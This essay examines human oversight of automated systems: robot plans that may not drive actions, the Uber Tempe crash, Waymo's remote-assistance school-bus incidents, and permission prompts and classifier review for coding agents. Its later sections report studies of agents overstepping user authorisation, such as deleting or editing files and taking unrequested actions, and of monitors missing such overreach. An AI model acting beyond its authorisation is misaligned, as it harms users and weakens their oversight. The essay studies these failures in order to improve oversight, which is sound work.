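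*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks. All ten tasks start from the same scene, so the image alone doesn't reveal the goal. The researchers replaced object names in the instruction or the plan, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", and ran 600 episodes in each condition.

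| Instruction | Written plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Plan based on the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both, but a correct plan raised its success rate by 47.8 points, with an improvement on all ten tasks. Only the plan named the right goal, so the plan's text must have influenced the movement. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that a correct plan would bring the robot to within 5–15 points of its normal success rate, but it remained 38 points short. The wrong instruction probably still had some influence, or the conflict between the two texts may have made the model perform worse.

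Karnik and colleagues obtained a very different result with the same model. They trained a second model to steer DeepThinkVLA towards correct statements as it wrote. Its statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, as judged by Claude Opus 5. But over 1,509 episodes, the robot's success rate stayed about the same, at 78.9% before and 78.3% after. The steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. (In a driving model, the same method did reduce collisions.)

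They then replaced the text outright in 100 episodes.

| Text supplied to the model | Success |
|---|---|
| Model's own | 86% |
| Correct description and plan | 89% |
| Objects misidentified | 87% |
| Actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though a test of this size could miss an effect of up to about 10 points. The text had some influence, since removing it changed the gripper command in 18.6% of the affected blocks. But supplying the correct text changed the command in 19.1%, and supplying gibberish changed it in 22.2%. Tests that only measure how much the action shifts when the reasoning changes, such as the one in *Fast ECoT* (2025), can therefore show that the movement depends on the text, but not that it follows the text's meaning.

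The two experiments conflict mainly over object names. With a correct instruction, wrong names in the plan lowered performance by 20.8 points in the first experiment and had no measurable effect in the second. The choice of tasks probably explains much of this difference. Trinh and colleagues found losses of only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three LIBERO task sets, where the scene or the task format reveals more of the goal. The average loss over all four sets is about 8 points. If Karnik and colleagues spread their 100 episodes evenly over the four sets, some disagreement remains, because their 95% interval runs from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain. They also used scenes with distracting objects and altered lighting and textures, and the two teams changed the names in different ways.

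A person could probably redirect a robot running DeepThinkVLA to another object by editing its plan, at least when the scene allows more than one goal. There is little reason to expect that editing the plan's description of the grip would correct how the robot holds the object. Other models may respond better to edits. Trinh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which plans rewritten from human feedback raised another robot model's success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

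At 20 actions per second, a block of ten actions lasts half a second, which is too short for anyone to read and rewrite a paragraph. The robot would have to pause, or the overseer would need something closer to RT-H's short phrases and shortcut keys.

Some developers are removing written reasoning because producing it slows the robot down. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that a robot could keep the benefits of training on written reasoning even if it skipped the writing when it ran. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) also confines the reasoning to training. This makes the robot faster, but its overseer has no written plan to read or correct.

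## Driverless cars: what the car reports and what it asks

A robot at a kitchen counter can often pause while its overseer works out what has gone wrong, but a car at 70 km/h covers about 20 metres every second, which leaves very little time to notice and correct an error. In 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian but warned its operator only a fifth of a second before the collision. In 2026, a car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, sent a question to a remote worker, and drove on after receiving the wrong answer.

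### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system and was testing it with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs it from the car's data.

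The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system reported no sensor failures. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead.

Software then labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that came with the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

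Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position does not show which way a person is walking or how fast, so each new label removed the evidence that the woman was crossing the road.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
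| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Yes |

The software never labelled the woman correctly. According to the NTSB, the software's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. For most of the car's approach, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane, both of which would have kept her out of the car's path.

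At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right. Three tenths of a second later, the car could no longer get past her.

In terms of the textbook controller, the sensors provided good enough percepts, but the "remember" function discarded information that the "command" function needed.

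### One second without braking

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert when it began. Uber added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently.

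If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, rather than braking as hard as possible to soften the impact. In Tempe the suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

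A rough calculation shows the effect of the lost history. At 20 metres per second, a car whose braking builds up to 7 m/s² at the permitted rate needs about 42 metres to stop. When the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, at 2.6 seconds, the car was about 50 metres away, so it could have stopped within its own limits if it had predicted her path correctly. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away, which was too close to stop.

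Those limits were software settings, though, and the brakes could slow the car faster. Tempe police estimated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the distance it covered before the brakes took full effect. It might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

### The operator as the emergency brake

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but gave her little help in recognising them. A dashboard tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, and let her record unusual events. She re-engaged the system 19 minutes before the crash, and from then on the tablet showed nothing that required a response.

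Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She last looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it, when the alert had not yet sounded.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. When police repeated the approach at the same time of night, an officer driving the car could see a person in dark clothes from 194 metres away.

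The agency also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system in control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People who repeatedly watch a system handle the same task tend to stop watching closely, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars a few months earlier. Sterz and colleagues require that overseers be able to keep paying attention, which depends partly on the employer, who decides how long and how monotonous the watching is.

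Volvo had built its own collision warning and automatic braking into the car, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably optimistic. Even so, there is a case for leaving the second system on, because an independent system can catch errors the first one makes.

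Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second suppression, kept Volvo's system on, and put a second operator back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

### How remote assistance works

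A car with no operator on board needs human help from elsewhere when its software can't interpret a scene. Companies provide this through *remote assistance*, in which a worker in an office gives the car information or advice over a data connection while the software continues to drive.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they do this. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks can carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no worker responds. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gives more detail about the exchange between car and worker in the company's reply.

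At Waymo, the car always starts the exchange with a worker. Workers do not monitor particular vehicles. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a worker with the right certification, who answers and then returns to the pool. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving in the meantime, and Waymo writes that it resolves the "vast majority" of requests itself before a worker has answered.

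About 70 workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the workforce is in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest is in the Philippines. A one-way message between a car and a centre typically takes 150 milliseconds if the centre is in the United States and 250 milliseconds if it is abroad. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", mostly because a person has to look at the scene and enter a response.

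What the worker sees is harder to establish, because Waymo's letter doesn't describe the screen. Zoox's reply states that its workers can see and hear what the car's system does, and can see the system's next planned action. If Waymo's workers see less, they may not know what will happen when they answer.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the driving system can use or reject workers' advice. Waymo also has a tool that lets a worker move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla gives its workers more power, allowing them to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

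The worker's answer also gives the car information about the road, so the reply channel is part of the car's sensing interface. A mistaken answer can have the same effect as a faulty sensor.

### A school bus in Austin

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

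A bus had stopped on a wide street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

A Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went past, and then the worker replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and a vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the stopped bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and there was no crash.

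The NTSB published this account in March 2026. In September it was still labeled "preliminary", and the agency had not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a researcher who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. Koopman also pointed out that the NTSB can make recommendations but cannot order changes.

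The preliminary account establishes the order of events. If it is right about the lights and stop arms, the worker's answer was wrong, but the account doesn't explain why. The worker may have misread the picture or the question, or pressed the wrong button, or the picture may have been poor.

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

The question covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A worker who answers "No" might mean that it is another kind of bus, or that it is a school bus with its lights off. A worker who can't see the lights clearly might also choose "No" if there is no "can't tell" button. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published the list of possible answers.

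"Active signals" is also vague. A school bus has lights and stop arms, and a worker might look only at the lights. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a still picture could show them off even when they are flashing. Three short questions would avoid much of this confusion: "Is this a school bus?", "Are its red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" A worker who mistakenly answered no to the last question might still answer yes to the second, and the car could wait because the answers conflict.

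The wording also omits the consequence of the answer. If a "No" will send the car past the bus, the worker should know that before answering. The prompt "The car will pass this bus if you answer No" would take slightly longer to read, but it would make clear which mistake is dangerous. People who approve the actions of software agents also need to know what their answers will cause.

A mistaken "Yes" usually just delays the car at the roadside, whereas a mistaken "No" could kill a child. "No" should therefore require more evidence, even if both answers take up equal space on the screen.

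### Who has the final say

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, argues that the Austin incident "casts doubt on this claim", because the car followed the worker's answer and broke the law.

Zoox makes a stronger promise than Waymo. Zoox writes that its car would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk. Waymo writes only that its system "can also reject" suggestions and that the company designed it to refuse unsafe paths. A car that can reject bad advice may still accept some of it, so the incident doesn't contradict Waymo's literal words, but it weakens the reassurance most readers would take from them.

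A check for unsafe paths might not have helped in Austin anyway, because the worker answered a question of fact rather than suggesting a path. If the lane beside the bus was empty, the car could have detected no obstacles and still been wrong to proceed, since the law requires drivers to wait for children who may not have stepped into the road yet. The software had to recognise the bus's signals, but it had asked for help with that, and a system that asks because it is unsure has little basis for overruling the answer.

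The Markey report describes the car as "relying on" the worker's information, which goes slightly further than the evidence. According to the NTSB, the car moved after the reply, so the answer probably mattered, but the car's internal records would be needed to show whether it would have stayed where it was without a reply.

The report also raises the possibility that the worker lacked an American driving licence or that a slow connection supplied outdated information. Neither explanation seems likely. The worker was in Michigan, and the licensing complaint concerns Waymo's workers in the Philippines. The bus's signals were active before and after the reply, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have made "No" correct. A much longer delay might have, if the worker was looking at a picture from before the bus activated its signals.

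Better data could settle much of the dispute. The most useful figures would be how often a worker's answer conflicts with the car's estimate, and how often the car then rejects the worker's answer. All seven companies refused to disclose even how often workers intervene, and Waymo called such figures confidential business information.

### Testing an answer against the car's own sensors

The car could treat a worker's answer as one more piece of evidence, to be weighed against the evidence from its cameras. Suppose the cameras give a 90% chance that the bus's signals are active, and a worker gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. (Both figures are invented for this example.) By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is:

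(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

So even after a very reliable worker answers "No", there is still a 16% chance that the car is about to pass an active school bus. If the cameras had given a 50% chance instead, a "No" would reduce it to 2%. Waymo might reasonably want the risk below 0.1% before the car moves, so one answer would not be enough in either case.

A second worker could help. Two separate "No" answers would lower the chance to about 0.04% with the cameras at 50%, but only to about 0.4% with the cameras at 90%, so the car should keep waiting in the second case.

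This calculation assumes that the cameras and the workers make mistakes independently. If the workers look at pictures from the same cameras, glare on the lens could mislead them all, and a second "No" would add very little information. The car could collect better evidence by watching the lights through several flashes, looking for the stop arm with another camera, or, if it is safe, moving slightly to change the angle.

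Some evidence doesn't depend on the car's cameras. Koopman mentions apps that track school buses, and Waymo could have used these to avoid the buses. A car that received data from such an app showing a school bus on its morning round could start with a higher estimate and require stronger evidence before passing.

However, a car that waits whenever its evidence conflicts will sometimes block traffic behind a parked bus. It could do this less often by sending another worker a more specific question, such as whether a particular red shape in the picture is a stop arm. Waymo already has a reason to avoid unnecessary stops, and an earlier attempt to keep its cars from obstructing buses went wrong.

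### The recall and the other school-bus incidents

The federal inquiry began before the Austin exchange. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025).

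In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, some that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The explanation does not mention remote workers. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, the last from 14 November, and reported no collisions.

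Waymo finished installing a software fix for illegal school bus passing on 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the updates. The district told CBS News for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year there by 1 December. The district also said that Waymo had refused its request to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses. In what he called a back-of-the-envelope estimate, Koopman put Waymo's rate of school-bus violations at perhaps ten times that of human drivers.

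The corrected software is supposed to prioritize staying stopped for an active school bus over getting out of its way. This rule works only once the car has detected that the bus's signals are active. In January, the remote worker's "No" may have kept the software from applying the rule. If so, the failure was different from the one in the recall, although in both cases a bystander would see a car stop for a bus and then drive past it. Only the January case has a published exchange with a remote worker, so there is no basis for blaming remote workers for the other incidents.

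In November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had completed the correction. NHTSA will examine what caused these later incidents and whether the correction was adequate, which it has not yet determined.

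Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on the violation being recorded. Austin's buses carry cameras that photograph passing vehicles, while Koopman notes that the reports in Atlanta depended on people who happened to see the cars.

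## Approval prompts: what a person sees before an agent acts

The question sent to the remote worker in Michigan left out what the car would do next, and users of coding agents often answer questions with the same omission. Before an agent runs a command, its harness can pause and ask the user for permission. This *permission prompt* describes the proposed action and lets the user allow or refuse it, so it is both an oversight display and a reply channel. The user has one advantage over the operator in Tempe, because the agent doesn't act until the user answers.

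### A short command with hidden effects

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Other coding agents have similar modes. Suppose the greenhouse grower asks such an agent to install the software for a new sensor, and this prompt appears:

```
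Run this command?
python3 setup.py
[Yes]   [Yes, and don't ask again]   [No]
```

The command runs the instructions in a file called setup.py. Many projects have a file of this name, and it usually installs something, so the request looks routine. The prompt doesn't show what is in the file, which might be:

```
import os, shutil
os.makedirs("logs", exist_ok=True)
shutil.copy("defaults.json", "settings.json")
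```

The second line creates a folder for logs. The third replaces the grower's settings, including the target temperature, with the factory defaults. The grower can type the settings in again, so the harm is small, but the grower approved the change without knowing about it.

The prompt is faithful, since it displays exactly the command that will run. It is also checkable, because the grower could open setup.py first. But checking takes time and some knowledge of Python, and the file may call other files. The second button, "don't ask again", makes matters worse if the harness stores only the text of the command, because the approval then covers later runs even if the agent has rewritten setup.py in the meantime.

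### What 290 reports have in common

The command "python3 setup.py" comes from a real report. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of 13 agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm by the agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its labels.

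Many reports were attributed to several causes. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218, and the user's review to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, which many developers call "YOLO mode". In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide.

Long commands can be as uninformative as short ones. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's Codex had to replace one word in one file. Its approval prompt showed a line of shell code that checked that the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The option not to be asked again covered "sed -i", which can edit any file the user has permission to change.

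Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harmful cases involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse. These reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because people write about lost files and not about the thousands of approvals that went well. They also can't show how many losses a better prompt would have prevented. But in more than a quarter of the reports, the user saw no prompt because they had approved all actions in advance.

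### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company attributed this partly to *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. In August 2026, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably routine, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. That comparison is only suggestive, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The settings people choose are better evidence, as a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched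 off.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%, so care with code doesn't seem to carry over to actions. Developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), even after adjustment for how much each person used agents.

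These are self-reports, but records of behaviour also suggest a drift towards approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by agents, reports that 65% of the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably became more approving over time.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in *auto mode*. In this mode a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The announcement includes an experiment that supports the change, but Anthropic had an interest in the result.

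A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. Anthropic then tested the classifier on the same commands.

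People refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports that only the classifier was right on 800 commands and only the person was right on 6. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

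The classifier stopped 937 commands and missed 116. People caught about one in twenty of those it missed, so requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the number stopped only to 943.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

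### What the test leaves open

The largest omission is the classifier's false alarm rate in this test, since a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In March, Anthropic reported that its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. That is reassuring, but it was for an earlier version of the classifier and a different set of actions.

In the March evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee asked for. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch these actions in their own work.

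The test conditions are a second reason for caution. The testers had no files of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they were the kind its classifier handles best.

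Even if people were three times as careful with their own projects, they would catch about 41%, less than half of the classifier's score. The test is good evidence that a typical person clicking through prompts is a weak safeguard. It doesn't measure how well someone does when slowly reviewing a few important actions, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

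The company also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Developers can respond to weak human review by stating an action's consequences in the prompt, letting users set rules beforehand, asking for approval less often, or having software do the review.

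### Prompts that state consequences

A better prompt might have to show more than the next action. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and tool are acceptable and the file name looks harmless, so the request is wrong only because the file's contents came from the raw invoices.

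*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of case to test four displays. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per display, each judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests. The simplest display showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

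The fourth contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the result. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It linked these facts to the events behind them and left the reader to decide whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time | Brier score |
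|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who always answers "50% sure" scores 0.25.

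Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the short description. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since the two simpler displays omitted the restriction that the request might break.

The effect of the arrangement alone is less certain. After adjustment for the type of task and other factors, people's approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 points lower with the consequence display than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People were also about five seconds faster with the consequence display, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The arrangement gave no benefit when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, with people approving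 7 of 30 such requests under each display.

Wrongful refusals matter more than they appear to in the table, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, and people approved and refused at the same rates as in the study, replacing the short description with the consequence display would prevent about three unsafe approvals and add about 58 wrongful refusals. In practice the rates would probably change, since people who rarely see an unsafe request may stop looking for one.

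The best argument for these prompts is that people can't judge information they haven't seen, and the study supports this. The main objection is that the user comes to depend on the software that writes the statement. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations. The user isn't shown the violations it misses, and a calm, specific sentence about a file's origin may be more reassuring than a bare command. Reading 100 prompts a day at 33 seconds each would also take about 55 minutes.

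### Rules set in advance

A user could make many of these decisions once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this approach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions, went beyond those tasks.

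One group approved every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve everything | Automated review first | Own rules |
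|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved, when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, with an adjusted rate 20.1 points below that of the people who approved everything (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). Their rate was also 14.5 points below the automated-review group's, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had added participants to the rules group later because it had too few. The gap between the rules and approve-everything groups was similar, at 25 points, when only randomly assigned participants were counted.

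The rules failed mainly because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which left the decision to a prompt during the day. People then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. That figure may exclude stricter people who chose "never", but this can't explain the whole result, since the group blocked less even when automatic blocks are counted.

Wrongful refusals were rare. The approve-everything group allowed 94% of the necessary actions and the automated-review group 97%, and the group with rules did about as well. Rules did not reliably save time over a day this short, because writing them took time too. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so feeling in control is a poor indicator of how well a design protects people.

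The "unrequested" label is debatable in some cases. One prompt was about phoning the airport to confirm the flight. Everyone in the rules group who saw it approved it, and many users would welcome the call. Approving it is hardly the same kind of error as approving a command that wipes a disk.

Rules can work without a person's attention. In Yan's simulated day, a "never" rule for private information would have stopped every unrequested action involving it without blocking any necessary ones, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. The main objection to broad rules is that people can't foresee the cases they will cover, so they avoid committing to one.

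Narrower permissions may help. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built prompts that offer limited permissions, such as searching only within one folder, and tested them with 16 people. Before the test, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. With the new prompts, people granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% with the usual buttons. The software asked again whenever the agent went outside the limits. So people will grant a lasting permission if it is narrow enough, but a test with 16 volunteers can't show whether this prevents harm.

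### Fewer prompts

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's limited attention. A system that sends 500 approval prompts a day may therefore be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer has little attention left when the dangerous request arrives.

An agent can ask for approval less often if its mistakes are reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, which moves most of the review to the end of the task. The agent still needs approval to read sensitive files, because a leaked password can't be made secret again. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still awaiting the user's approval. The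 system can undo changes to files, but not a sent email or a payment.

For everything else, someone has to decide which actions should trigger a prompt. Simple filters do this badly because they match only the text of a command. A filter that stops the delete command `rm` won't stop a Python program that deletes the same file. People also don't fully agree on which actions are risky. When reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* labelled 125 actions as risky or not, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

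It is also unclear whether people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. In Yan's study, the automated-review group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. This is weak evidence, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object more broadly, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that people who rarely need to intervene lose the skills and awareness that intervening requires. The inattentive operator in Tempe is an example of what worries them. They recommend deliberate friction at important points, along with training and rotation of reviewers, but their position paper doesn't test these measures.

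### Automated review

The best argument for letting software review an agent's actions is that it doesn't get tired. It can also raise some false alarms without causing much trouble. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, then at the rates Anthropic published in March, its classifier would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones. Forty unnecessary prompts would annoy a person, but an agent can usually find another way to proceed when an action is blocked.

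The main objection is that the software's criteria for danger may differ from the user's. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions through auto mode and counted the actions that went outside what the user had authorised, such as deleting a folder in a different project. Auto mode stopped 6 of 291, while their own system detected 278. The comparison favours their system because they defined the boundaries it was built to detect, and many of the 291 actions may have been harmless. But it shows that a classifier can do well on clearly dangerous commands and still allow actions the user never authorised. The classifier is also a model from the same company as the agent, so the two might share some blind spots.

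These remedies can work together. Software could block clearly dangerous actions, apply the user's narrow rules, and send a person only the uncertain cases, in prompts that state the consequences and any missing evidence. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement, and it would still depend on the person reading the few prompts that remain.

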